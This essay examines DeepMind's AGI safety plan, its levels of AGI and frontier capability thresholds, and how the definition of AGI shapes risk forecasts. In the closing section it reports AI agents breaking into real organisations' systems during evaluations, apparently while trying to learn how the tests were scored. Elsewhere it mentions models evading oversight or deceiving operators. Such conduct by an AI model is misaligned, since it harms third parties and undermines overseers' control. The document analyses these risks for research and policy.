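The plan addresses only misuse and misalignment, in which someone or something works against the safeguards. Mistakes involve no adversary, so ordinary engineering methods such as testing and gradual release should work. Shah and colleagues argue these methods already make severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely. They leave out structural risks because each needs its own solution, often a new law or institution that a single company can't create.

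The plan leaves out structural risks based on what a developer can do about them, not on how dangerous they are. So even if all its safeguards work, the plan doesn't cover everything that could go wrong with exceptional AGI.

### What triggers safeguards in practice

DeepMind's actual triggers are the critical capability levels in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). A critical capability level is the minimum ability that a model would need to cause severe harm in a foreseeable way if it had no safeguards. The company published the first version in May 2024, and in July 2026 the newest one listed by Google DeepMind was version 3.1, from 17 April 2026. It has five critical levels:

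| Critical capability level | What the model does | Recommended security level |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear uplift 1 | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm at severe scale | 2+ |
| Cyber uplift 1 | Gives attackers enough help with high-impact cyberattacks to add expected harm at severe scale | 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation 1 (exploratory) | Systematically and substantially changes beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, adding expected harm at severe scale | 2+ |
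| Machine-learning research acceleration 1 | Has sped up AI progress substantially compared with historical rates | 3 |
| Machine-learning research automation 1 | Can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same total cost | 4 |

The security levels describe how well a company should protect a model's weights from theft. "Uplift" means help beyond what an attacker could get without generative AI. To measure uplift for cyberattacks, Google DeepMind studied examples of high-impact attacks, asked experts to estimate the cost of each step, and considered how much AI could reduce that cost.

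None of the five levels includes the term AGI or a percentile. The last is closest to a general standard, because a research team has to plan, write code, run experiments and interpret the results. But a system could automate all that work and still be poor at law or medicine.

DeepMind tests its models against these levels and sets an earlier "alert threshold" for each, so it has time to prepare. Once a model reaches a critical level, the company must make a safety case, a reasoned argument that its safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Senior staff review the case before the model's release. For the two research levels, they also review risky uses inside Google. The framework refers readers to the safety plan for details of the safeguards.

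Google reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level, according to a copy of the report on ConductAtlas, which archives company documents. Google has since released stronger models, including Gemini 4 Argon, so this result doesn't show which thresholds its best model has reached.

Version 3.1 also added "tracked capability levels" for harm that is significant but not severe. One covers a model that can learn about its situation and evade basic oversight well enough that Google DeepMind can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. This is close to the deception that Morris and colleagues use to illustrate the danger of Level 4 and above. A model could reach this tracked level without being at the 99th percentile on most tasks.

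DeepMind may still release a model that reaches a threshold if it decides that the added risk is small because other public models have similar abilities and weaker safeguards. This reasoning may be right for a single release, but if every developer used it, the least careful one would set the standard for all of them. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, welcomes the tracked levels but criticises the company for relying on its own judgment with little accountability to outsiders.

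### What other developers do

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that a model had critical cyber capabilities under its Preparedness Framework, which sets thresholds for dangerous abilities. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one step lower, at "High". On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level. OpenAI gave the rating before it launched the model and before its president said he thought AGI had arrived, and the rating didn't depend on whether he was right.

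Anthropic has separate thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it reported that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not crossed the higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons. Here too, Anthropic did not have to decide whether Mythos 5 was an AGI.

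These companies' approach is common. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve developers and lists thresholds for specific capabilities among their shared features. One of the twelve policies, from the company Magic, is called an "AGI Readiness Policy". Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes an emerging agreement among the forum's member companies on the main thresholds for cyberattacks.

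### Specific thresholds or a general level?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues for thresholds based on specific abilities, because abilities will arrive at different times and there will be no clear moment when someone achieves AGI. It says policy should follow three abilities: sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology, and AI research without human help. It warns that a system could threaten national security and still not count as AGI because it can't fold clothes or drive a car. DeepMind's scale avoids that problem by leaving out physical tasks, but a system could still be dangerous while failing too many cognitive tasks to reach Level 4.

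OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra the highest cyber rating, although the published evidence fits only Level 1 or 2 on DeepMind's scale. If OpenAI had waited for exceptional AGI before adding safeguards, it would have added them too late. Testers can also check for a specific ability today, whereas a system's level depends on how many tasks it has to pass, so the same system can be at Level 1 or Level 4. A company that wanted to avoid costly safeguards could require more tasks to keep its system at a lower level.

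Specific thresholds cover only the dangers someone has already thought of. In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind says it keeps looking for other ways its models could help people cause harm, which suggests that it doesn't consider its list of dangers complete. A model could also be below every threshold and still be dangerous because of how its abilities combine. The thresholds depend on judgment too, since phrases such as "severe scale" and "substantially" have no exact values.

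Imagining an exceptional AGI helps with the first of these problems because it makes researchers consider what a system could do if it matched top specialists in most fields, including fields that nobody has linked to a known threat. It also gives them a reason to start work on amplified oversight early. That research could take years, and they might have only months if they waited for a system to reach a threshold.

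A company can use a general AGI level to choose what to research and specific thresholds to decide when to apply what it has learned. Whether its strongest safeguards can wait therefore depends on how close its models are to each of its critical capability levels, rather than on how far they are from AGI.

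## Is AGI defined well enough to evaluate scientifically?

When DeepMind published its safety plan in April 2025, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the nonprofit AI Now Institute, told TechCrunch that AGI was too ill-defined to be "rigorously evaluated scientifically". The institute's short notice of the article, *DeepMind's 145-page paper on AGI safety may not convince skeptics*, repeats the phrase but gives no reasons for the claim.

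Khlaaf's phrase could cover several complaints. People use "AGI" in different senses, the threshold is vague, and there is no agreed test. Any definition of intelligence also depends on values, and the companies that sell AI write some of the definitions. A better scale would solve some of these problems but not others.

### Google's reply

In *Google DeepMind 145-page paper predicts AGI will match human skills by 2030*, Nolan (2025) reports that a Google spokesperson said the plan's approach could apply to more than one definition of AGI and that a strict definition was "not central to our argument". The spokesperson added that Google's risk assessment prioritizes foreseeable long-term capabilities.

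This is a good answer for the safeguards, since none of them depends on whether a model is an AGI. Aguilera Briones (2026) makes a similar distinction in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, an audit of AGI definitions. Researchers can study whether a system deceives people without settling what to call it, but a law or contract that takes effect when AGI arrives can't work until someone says what counts as AGI.

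The reply is weaker for the plan's forecast. Shah and colleagues consider it plausible that exceptional AGI will arrive by 2030. Without a way to test whether a system has reached that level, nobody will be able to tell in 2030 whether it has arrived.

### Rival meanings

Google used "AGI" in two senses in the same week. In a public announcement of the plan, Google (2025) described AGI as AI that is "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks", but the plan itself is about exceptional AGI, a much higher standard. In their 2026 paper on superintelligence, DeepMind researchers used "AGI" for a system at the human median, while the directors of the DeepMind Institute require an AGI to have every cognitive capability that people have.

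*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) calls this problem the illusion of consensus. People who use the same word assume that they share a goal, so they don't discuss what the goal should be. One of the paper's examples is a reported agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft that counts AGI as achieved only when OpenAI's systems can generate at least $100 billion in profits. OpenAI's charter doesn't mention profits. A company could earn that much from a fairly narrow product, or lose money on a very general system.

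Politicians also hear the word "AGI" without a definition. According to Tech Policy Press' *Should AGI really be the goal of artificial intelligence research*, Masayoshi Son of the investment company SoftBank told President Trump in January 2025 to expect AGI within his term. Nobody can check that prediction without knowing what Son would count as AGI.

To show how much depends on the definition, Aguilera Briones takes a claim typical of the years 2023 to 2025: that AI systems were already AGI because they outperformed a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The answer changes with what the definition measures:

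| What the definition measures | Were those systems AGI? |
|---|---|
| Performance on a chosen set of tasks | Yes, if the set is broad enough and the systems really did better |
| Ability to do most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | Unclear without evidence that the systems could replace workers |
| Performance and generality (Levels of AGI) | Only Emerging AGI, below the level that best fits the usual meaning |
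| Ten human mental abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | No, partly because the systems couldn't store long-term memories |
| Efficiency at learning new skills (François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests) | No, because the best entry in a 2025 competition solved only 24% of a set of puzzles that people find easy |

The claim sounds more demanding than it is because it compares the systems with a well-educated adult. Hendrycks and colleagues use the same comparison, but they require a system to match such an adult across all ten abilities. Someone who makes the claim can pick the tasks on which the systems do well.

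The evidence in the table is also getting old. GPT-6 Astra has since done far better on a later version of Chollet's tests, so the last answer might now be different. The newer result wouldn't change the answer for Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, because learning the rules of a game doesn't show that a system can remember them a month later.

One reply is that scientists often measure something before they agree on what it is. People used thermometers long before physicists had a good theory of temperature. But different thermometers usually agreed about which of two rooms was warmer, which gave people reason to think the thermometers were measuring the same thing. Aguilera Briones argues that DeepMind's levels, Hendrycks and colleagues' test and Chollet's puzzles measure three different things. Researchers could check this by giving the same models all three kinds of test and seeing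 whether the tests rank the models in the same order. If so, the tests might have something in common even though they have different criteria for calling a model "AGI".

Scientists can use a term with several meanings if they say which one they intend. Morris and colleagues do this by comparing nine definitions and then giving their own. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues credit them with examining the disagreements openly. The objection that "AGI" has several meanings therefore applies much more to a claim that leaves the term undefined than to a claim about Level 2 or Level 4.

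### A vague threshold

Morris and colleagues use percentiles to define the levels of AGI, but they don't specify what share of tasks counts as "most" or how much skill makes an adult "skilled". Suppose a company announces an Expert AGI, and a tester finds that it falls below the 90th percentile on a third of the tasks. The company can reply that it still meets the threshold on most of them. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call this underspecification, and one of its effects is that no result can prove a claim wrong.

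Testers can rule some ratings in or out even without a pass mark for "most" tasks. If they agreed on 100 tasks and a comparison group for each, a system that reached the 50th percentile on only 40 tasks would not be a Competent AGI, because 40 out of 100 can't be "most". A system that reached it on all 100 would be at least a Competent AGI. The missing pass mark matters only for systems that succeed on more than half of the tasks but not all of them. A different list of tasks could still give a different result.

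A rating for a single task doesn't need a definition of "most". Chess players can check whether Stockfish beats every human, and that is enough to place it at Level 5 for chess. Vagueness is a bigger problem for the table's general column, which includes exceptional AGI.

Testers could remove much of the vagueness by choosing a pass mark, but they would have to choose it before seeing the results. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues distinguish exploratory research, which looks for interesting patterns, from confirmatory research, which tests a prediction made in advance. They worry that AI researchers often present exploratory research as confirmatory. For example, a company might try a model on 200 tasks, find that it does well on 120 of them, and publish those 120 as its AGI benchmark. The scores would be accurate, but the model couldn't have failed. To test a claim about AGI, researchers should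 publish the tasks, the comparison group and the pass mark before they run the test.

### No agreed test

Khlaaf's criticism is strongest on testing. The levels paper doesn't include a test, so when the safety plan came out in 2025, there was no agreed way to tell whether a system had reached the level the plan covered.

DeepMind researchers have since said much the same. Burnell and colleagues begin their March 2026 paper by stating that there is "no clear framework for measuring progress" toward AGI. Morris, Legg and Dafoe, who helped design the levels, co-wrote the paper.

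Burnell and colleagues write that the lack of a clear measure encourages subjective claims, could hinder responsible governance, and leaves the benefits and risks of future systems poorly understood. A developer whose safety plan covers exceptional AGI therefore can't use the scale by itself to tell how close such a system is.

They don't concede that AGI is meaningless or impossible to measure. Their protocol supplies part of what the levels paper lacked, but it still needs good tests for several faculties and scores from a large group of people.

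Even with a complete set of tests, researchers would still need to show that the tests measure the right thing. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point to a long debate over whether "language understanding" benchmarks measure understanding. They also criticise researchers who described a model as showing "imagination" because it could link particular objects to a wider visual scene. That skill may be useful, but the researchers would need further evidence that it is what people mean by imagination.

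Psychologists' standardised tests don't solve this problem. Two testers who follow the instructions should get similar scores for the same person, but Aguilera Briones notes that this agreement doesn't show that a score means the same thing for a machine as it does for a person.

Some machine abilities have no close human equivalent. A language model, for example, receives text directly, while people read it by sight or touch. Burnell and colleagues propose that an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person who sees it on a page. Other systems can sense distance with lasers, and there is no human score to compare them with. Burnell and colleagues expect AI systems to develop more abilities that don't fit their list, and they plan to revise it.

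An agreed test would also create an incentive to beat it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that researchers chase top scores because they bring money and prestige, even when the scores are a poor guide to how a model will perform in use. They are somewhat sceptical even of Chollet's ARC tests, which they think have become another such target. Keeping a test's questions private can stop a developer from training on the answers, but the developer can still train heavily on similar questions.

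### How DeepMind's scale compares with other definitions

Aguilera Briones, a researcher at the Universidad Internacional de Investigación México, audited definitions of AGI to find out which could settle a public dispute over whether AGI has arrived. The audit groups definitions by what they count as an achievement, then marks one example from each group low, partial or high on five criteria. It also records who controls each example definition, but gives no mark for this. Aguilera Briones doesn't add the marks into a total, because that would hide the differences between definitions.

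These are the marks for four of the definitions:

| Question | Levels of AGI | OpenAI's charter | Hendrycks and colleagues | Chollet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can people turn it into a test and agree on the result? | Partial | Partial | High | High |
| Does it require a wide range of abilities? | High | Partial | High | High |
| Does it say whether AGI has to act autonomously? | High | Partial | Partial | Partial |
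| Does it say exactly what standard a system has to meet? | Partial | Partial | High | High |
| Does it keep the same meaning over time? | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |

DeepMind's scale scores highest for including generality and for treating autonomy separately. It gets only "partial" for testing because it describes what future tests should be like but includes none. The percentiles also need more detail before anyone can apply them. Having several levels makes it harder to move a single threshold, but there is no fixed procedure for changing the levels or the tasks.

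The audit's "high" for generality seems generous. Under its rules, a definition gets "high" if it fixes the areas to test in advance or requires the system to cope with unfamiliar conditions, and "partial" if testers can choose or adjust the tasks when they apply it. Morris and colleagues make generality essential and include learning new skills, but they leave the choice of tasks to others, so another marker could reasonably have given "partial".

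This matters because a single person chose the definitions, wrote the criteria and gave the marks. Aguilera Briones acknowledges that nobody has checked whether independent markers would agree, and publishes the rules and reasons so that others can check. Until someone does, the written reasons are more useful than the marks.

The marks also depend on what the definition is for. A definition used to settle a contract must not be met too early, since money or legal rights may change hands when it is. Someone who wants an early warning of danger might accept a few false alarms. Aguilera Briones says that people who want such a warning should expect to weigh the criteria differently, so a "partial" in the table doesn't show that DeepMind's scale is a poor guide for safety planning.

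### Value judgements

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues compare intelligence to health and well-being. All three involve a judgement about which abilities or conditions are good to have. For example, no experiment could justify the choice to count writing contracts as a sign of intelligence but not comforting a grieving person.

In an earlier paper (2024), Blili-Hamelin and other researchers argued that people define AGI differently partly because they want different things from AI and from society, and that they would need to agree on political, social and ethical priorities before they could agree on a definition. The 2025 paper adds that researchers make these disagreements worse when they present their definition as purely technical. One of its examples is "universal intelligence", a proposal that Legg co-wrote in 2007.

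The levels paper, which Legg also co-wrote, is more open about its values because it calls for test tasks that people value. But Morris and colleagues don't say which people should decide, or what to do when they disagree. Leaving out physical tasks is also a choice about values. A system could reach the top of the scale without being able to bathe a patient or mend a pipe, although many people would value those skills more than a high score in logic.

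Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest that the people setting the standard could make the values behind a scale like DeepMind's visible by building it around particular risks. A society that worried most about cyberattacks could then check whether the scale gave them enough weight, and object if it didn't.

But value judgements don't prevent scientific measurement. Doctors may disagree about what it means to be healthy, but they can still measure blood pressure. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues themselves discuss research on fairness, where people use incompatible mathematical definitions. For example, a hiring program might accept the same percentage of men and women, or make mistakes about equally often for each, but it may not be able to do both. Researchers can measure either precisely, but they can't tell from the measurements which kind of fairness an employer should want.

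The same is true of AGI. Testers can measure whether a system outperforms 99% of translators, but they can't discover by experiment how much translation should count towards general intelligence. Aguilera Briones therefore expects the argument over AGI to continue however capable systems become. In 2023, for instance, a research team claimed to see "sparks" of AGI in an early version of a leading model. Other researchers largely agreed about what the model could do but argued over whether it counted as general intelligence.

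### The company that writes the scale

Google DeepMind builds AI systems and also wrote a scale for grading them. The unmarked part of the audit addresses this problem by examining who wrote a definition, who gains from the result, who decides whether a system has passed, whether outsiders can check or appeal, and who can change the rules. For DeepMind's levels, Aguilera Briones finds that the company has an interest in how its systems are rated and that only the researchers who wrote the levels paper have assigned ratings. There is no outside appeal and no published procedure for revisions.

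Aguilera Briones does not treat this as evidence that the ratings are wrong. Morris and colleagues put Google's own chatbots at Level 1, which seems too low to be advertising. But a low rating doesn't prove that a company is impartial, because it may want investors to believe that AGI is close and regulators to believe that it is far away.

OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft shows why control over the definition of AGI can matter. Under the terms in force from 2019, OpenAI reportedly had the right to make the initial decision that it had reached AGI. In October 2025 the companies announced that an independent panel of experts would check any such declaration, and that some of Microsoft's exclusive rights would last until AGI. In April 2026 they made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive and stopped tying the remaining payments to technological milestones. The companies didn't explain these changes,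 so the changes don't prove that the definition had failed.

Burnell and colleagues partly answer this objection by calling for outside audits of both the tasks and the results. DeepMind would still have written the list of faculties, and governments or the public would have no formal say in changing it. This is a good reason to want independent testing, but it doesn't show that AGI can't be tested, since a company with an interest in the result can still write a clear definition.

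### Should researchers give up on AGI?

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think the AI research community should stop treating AGI as its main goal. Two of the sixteen authors work at Google, so people within the company disagree about this too. Besides the problems with consensus, scientific method and hidden values, they describe three ways the goal can distort research.

The first is what they call the goal lottery, in which money, fashion or luck decides what researchers work on. Their example is deep learning, the approach behind today's leading systems, which researchers neglected for decades. It revived in the 2010s partly because suitable computer chips had become available. Researchers who all pursue AGI today could be neglecting something just as useful.

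Another problem, which they call generality debt, is that a developer who promises a system that can do anything can put off deciding what it is for and which kinds of generality are worth having. This makes the system harder to test. An engineer can test a bridge for the traffic it will carry, but nobody can list the normal operating conditions of a system that is supposed to work everywhere.

Finally, the pursuit of AGI can exclude people. Training the largest models costs more than most universities can afford, so a few companies set the direction of research. They may aim to replace doctors or teachers without asking them what would help. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend more specific and more varied goals, and a larger role for other disciplines and for the people AI affects.

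They also consider the reply that researchers should keep AGI as a goal and define it better, as Morris and colleagues tried to do. They admit that they can't rule this out, but they think much of AGI's appeal comes from giving the field one grand goal, which conflicts with having many specific ones. They also argue that the words "general" and "intelligence" encourage exaggerated hopes and fears, however carefully researchers define them.

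These are serious arguments about what researchers should aim for, but they don't show that AGI is impossible to measure. Someone could agree with Blili-Hamelin and colleagues about research goals and still use DeepMind's levels to describe what a system can do.

Specific goals would be easier to test, just as specific danger thresholds are. But anyone testing a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks still has to show that the tests resemble real attacks and decide how much harm is too much. Companies often write these standards too. Aguilera Briones notes that OpenAI's leaders make the final decisions under its framework for dangerous capabilities. Under its own policy, Anthropic also publishes risk reports and aims for outside review, but it still decides whether a model has crossed a threshold.

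If the field does want a single overall goal, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues propose supporting and benefiting human beings. That goal is at least as vague as AGI, because people disagree about what benefits them and whose interests should come first. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would address those disagreements through democratic debate, which may be the right approach but wouldn't give researchers a more precise measure.

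Aguilera Briones accepts that the audit isn't free of values either. Its criteria reflect one person's view of what a public standard needs, and the author would benefit professionally if governments adopted the paper's wider proposals. Aguilera Briones defends the audit on the grounds that it doesn't declare any system to be AGI and that readers can inspect and challenge its criteria. DeepMind could defend its levels in a similar way if it let outsiders check the ratings and contest the rules.

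The strongest objections to AGI in particular are therefore that "most" is vague and that there is no agreed test. Khlaaf was right about both in April 2025, and the 2026 protocol has only begun to address them. Researchers can't yet test a claim that a system is an exceptional AGI the way they can test whether it translates a set of documents better than 99% of translators.

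## How the choice of definition changes a claim about existential risk

In April 2025, several news outlets reported that Google DeepMind expected AGI by 2030 and that AGI could "permanently destroy humanity". Both claims come from the company's safety plan, but Shah and colleagues never combined them into one prediction. The reports also omitted that the plan is about exceptional AGI. Both the likely date and the size of the danger depend on which level of AGI someone means.

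### From the safety plan to the headlines

According to the headline of Nolan's article in Fortune, the paper "predicts AGI will match human skills by 2030". NDTV's *AI Could Achieve Human-Like Intelligence By 2030 And 'Destroy Mankind', Google Predicts* combined the 2030 date and the possible destruction of humanity into a single prediction.

Shah and colleagues write that they are "highly uncertain" about timing but find it plausible that powerful AI systems will exist by 2030. They don't give a percentage, and people use "plausible" for chances as different as 10% and 60%. They also warn against relying on any single forecast. The economist Herbert Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 2015, Armstrong and Sotala reviewed 95 predictions about AI and found that experts contradicted one another and that the experts' predictions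 looked no different from those of non-experts.

The plan's words about destroying humanity come from its definition of severe harm, which gives existential risks as the clear example. Shah and colleagues then write that they expect AGI "could pose potential risk of severe harm", a category that also includes lesser disasters. They give no probability of extinction in that passage.

AINews' *Google DeepMind Predicts AGI by 2030, Details Safety Plans in 145-Page Report* misquotes the plan. It has the researchers writing "We anticipate", followed by "the development of an Exceptional AGI before the end of the current decade". The second phrase appears in the plan only as the definition of "short timelines", but a reader who searched for it and found it might think they had confirmed the forecast.

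Axios' *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says* (2025) kept the original hedge, reporting that AGI "could plausibly arrive by 2030". But it described AGI as "better-than-human level AI", which could mean anything from Level 2 to Level 5.

The company made such mix-ups easy. Google used a weaker definition of AGI when it announced the plan, and wrote that AGI could arrive "within the coming years". Earlier in 2025, Hassabis had predicted the first AGI in five to ten years, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind CEO Demis Hassabis predicts first AGI systems within decade*. He meant a system with all the complicated capabilities that humans have. A reporter could therefore find three dates from one company, each for a different kind of system.

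An accurate version of the claim is that DeepMind's researchers find it plausible that exceptional AGI will exist by 2030, and think AGI could cause severe harm, possibly including an existential catastrophe. That is still a serious thing for an AI company to publish. Jack Clark, a co-founder of DeepMind's rival Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter Import AI (2025) that he was perplexed that such statements didn't attract more attention. He added that some people take them for marketing.

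### The premises of the claim

Anyone who claims that AGI could destroy humanity by a certain date is relying on four premises:

1. A system with the stated capability exists by then.
2. Its abilities make an existential catastrophe possible.
3. Someone uses it to cause one, or the system causes one itself.
4. The safeguards fail.

The probability of the whole claim is the probability of the first premise multiplied by the probability of each later premise, given that the earlier ones are true. The table shows this calculation for two kinds of system, using invented numbers. It counts each possible future once, under the highest level that any system has reached by 2030.

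| Premise | Competent or Expert AGI | Exceptional AGI |
|---|---|---|
| This is the highest level reached by 2030 | 30% | 20% |
| The system's abilities make a catastrophe possible | 10% | 50% |
| Someone, or the system, tries to cause one | 50% | 50% |
| The safeguards fail | 20% | 40% |
| **Chance of catastrophe if the level is reached** | **1%** | **10%** |
| **Contribution to the total risk** | **0.3%** | **2%** |

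In the remaining 50% of futures, no system gets past Emerging AGI. The example leaves out any risk in those futures, as well as superintelligence.

The first premise depends entirely on the definition, because a forecaster can't predict when AGI will arrive without deciding what counts as AGI. The second also depends heavily on it, because a system that matches top specialists in most fields could probably do more damage than one that matches the median professional.

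Some dangers depend on a particular ability, such as automating AI research, rather than on a system's general level. In Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), Hassabis said the leading companies were all focused on AI that speeds up its own development, which would make research faster but also bring risks. So far he saw only "soft self-improvement", in which coding agents make human engineers more productive.

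The third premise depends less on the definition. The chance of misuse depends partly on how many people have access to the system and how many of them want to do harm. The chance that a system causes harm itself depends partly on how its developers trained it. Neither chance follows from the system's percentile. This premise also doesn't fit structural risks, where a catastrophe could happen without any person or machine trying to cause it.

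The fourth depends only partly on the level of AGI. Safeguards that rely on human checking are more likely to fail at Level 4 than at Level 2. But security budgets, laws and the care a company takes also matter, and no definition of AGI covers them.

### Dating one system and fearing another

In the example, the total risk by 2030 is 0.3% plus 2%, or 2.3%.

A commentator might use "AGI" for anything from Level 2 upwards. The chance of AGI by 2030 is then 50% (30% plus 20%). If the commentator reads elsewhere that AGI would carry a 10% risk of catastrophe, without noticing that this estimate was for exceptional AGI, and multiplies the two, the result is 5%. This is more than twice the correct figure, because most of that 50% comes from Competent and Expert systems, which carry a risk of only 1%.

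The opposite mistake understates the danger. Someone who uses the strict definition to estimate when AGI will arrive, but the loose one to estimate how dangerous it is, would multiply 20% by 1% and get 0.2%, less than a tenth of the correct total.

Either definition works if people use it consistently. If "AGI" starts at Level 2, the risk given AGI is 2.3% divided by 50%, or 4.6%. If it starts at Level 4, the risk given AGI is 10%, and the 0.3% from weaker systems has to be added separately. Two people could publish "a 4.6% risk from AGI" and "a 10% risk from AGI" while agreeing about every number in the table. The total risk by 2030 is the same under both definitions, although the share attributed to AGI differs.

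Competent AGI could quickly lead to exceptional AGI, as the commentator might reply in defence of using the earlier date. Morris and colleagues think a system that learns new skills well may speed up progress to the next level. Shah and colleagues cite a survey in which AI researchers gave a median 20% chance of explosive growth in the two years after machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. A forecaster who expects a fast transition should raise the chance of exceptional AGI by 2030, rather than assign its risk to a weaker system. If every Competent or Expert AGI in the example became exceptional before 2030, the chance of exceptional AGI would be 50%, and 5% would be the correct total.

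The share of tasks that counts as "most" can cause the same error. Suppose a researcher estimates the 10% risk for a system at the 99th percentile on nine tasks out of ten. A company then announces an exceptional AGI that reaches that percentile on only six out of ten. Both use DeepMind's name for the level, but the estimate doesn't apply to the company's system, which may lack the abilities the researcher was worried about.

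### Forecasts for different definitions

Forecasts on the website Metaculus show how far the predicted date of AGI can move with the definition. The site has two long-running questions about AGI. The "weakly general" question requires a system to pass a fairly easy version of the Turing test, do well on a school mathematics exam, solve puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, and learn an old video game. The other question requires a system to pass a much harder Turing test, score highly on questions from many academic subjects and on programming problems, and use a robot to assemble a model car.

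The Forecasting Research Institute surveys superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, and a chosen panel of experts. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), it asked them about AI better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

| Forecast, made in 2026 | What has to exist | Middle estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
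| Metaculus, July | The first general AI system | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, April–May | Better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, April–May | The same | 2050 |

The two Metaculus dates are about four years apart. Both forecasts are from the same month, and each question had between 1,800 and 1,900 forecasters, so the different requirements probably explain most of the gap. The panel's dates are at least another 14 years later. The panel used a very demanding standard, but it also consisted of different people, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the definition.

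The panel's dates also assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median panellist gave an 80% chance. On that assumption, the experts gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2050, which implies roughly a 40% chance overall. The date by which they would give it a 50% chance overall is later than 2050. However, the institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

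Forecasters also change their estimates while keeping the same definition. Shah and colleagues describe how Ajeya Cotra estimated when "transformative AI", meaning AI with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution, would arrive. In 2020 her middle estimate was 2052, and two years later it was 2040.

None of these definitions matches Level 4. A system could meet the "weakly general" standard and still be worse than most professionals at their jobs. The harder Metaculus question requires a robot, which DeepMind's scale doesn't. The panel's standard sets a lower percentile than Level 4 but covers every non-physical occupation, so an exceptional AGI that was bad at one of those jobs would fail it. Someone estimating the probability of exceptional AGI by 2030 can use these dates as rough guides, but can't copy any of them into the first row of the premises table.

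*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) combines forecasts for different definitions of AGI. Its author, Anthony Aguirre, is a physicist who co-founded Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the dangers of AI. He cites forecasters who give AGI "by some definition" a 50% chance within two to five years, and refers readers to Metaculus's predictions for both "weak" and "full" AGI. The full AGI that he fears most can do essentially all human cognitive tasks at least as well as the top experts. A system could meet the criteria for either Metaculus question without being that capable, so the system he fears may arrive later than these forecasts suggest. He also offers other evidence that it is close, including the growth in computing power and what company leaders say.

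### Which risks come with which level

Morris and colleagues made a start on the list of risks that they wanted for each level:

| Level | Risks that Morris and colleagues expect |
|---|---|
| Narrow AI, Emerging AGI and Competent AGI | Mostly harm that stems from human actions, including accidental and malicious misuse; systems that do their tasks incorrectly |
| Expert AGI | Economic disruption and job losses as AI becomes able to replace workers in more industries; fewer errors |
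| Exceptional AGI and ASI | Many of the concerns about existential risk, such as a system that deceives its operators |
| ASI in particular | A large military or political advantage for the first country to have it |

"Levels of AGI" adds that fast progress from one level to the next could destabilise international relations if diplomacy and regulation can't keep up. That danger depends on the speed of progress rather than on any one level.

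Under Google DeepMind's levels, a claim that AGI could end humanity fits Level 4 or 5 much better than Level 2, the level closest to what most people mean by "AGI". A claim that AGI will cause mass unemployment fits Level 3. Someone who warns that "AGI" will first cause mass unemployment and then human extinction may therefore be talking about two different kinds of system.

Morris and colleagues' mapping of risks to levels is preliminary. They don't support it with data, and they write that a more complete analysis of the risks at each level is still needed. The mapping may also understate the likelihood of existential risk at the lower levels. Below Level 3 they expect human misuse, but a person who used a system with unusual skill in biology to start a pandemic could do enormous damage.

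Morris and colleagues also connect risks to how much people leave to the AI. People who use AI as a tool for routine work can lose their own skills, and those who use it as a consultant can trust it too much or be manipulated by it. They associate misalignment and the concentration of power with fully autonomous agents, which they think will probably become workable only with exceptional AGI or ASI.

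### What the incidents of 2026 add

In July 2026, AI agents broke into real computer systems. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a test of hacking skills. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during evaluations that people had set up incorrectly, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

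The published evidence puts the strongest models of 2026 at Level 1 or 2, where Morris and colleagues expected harm to come mostly from human actions. Human mistakes did contribute, since people designed the tests and were responsible for isolating the agents. But the agents also took unauthorised actions, behaviour that Morris and colleagues associated with much more capable systems. Developers had evidently given agents considerable freedom long before exceptional AGI.

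Whether these incidents count as misalignment in DeepMind's sense depends on what the systems knew. An agent that breaks into a company while recognising that its developer wouldn't want this is misaligned, but one that does so because it wrongly thinks the company's computers are part of the exercise has made a mistake. Clearer instructions might prevent that kind of mistake, but they wouldn't stop a misaligned agent.

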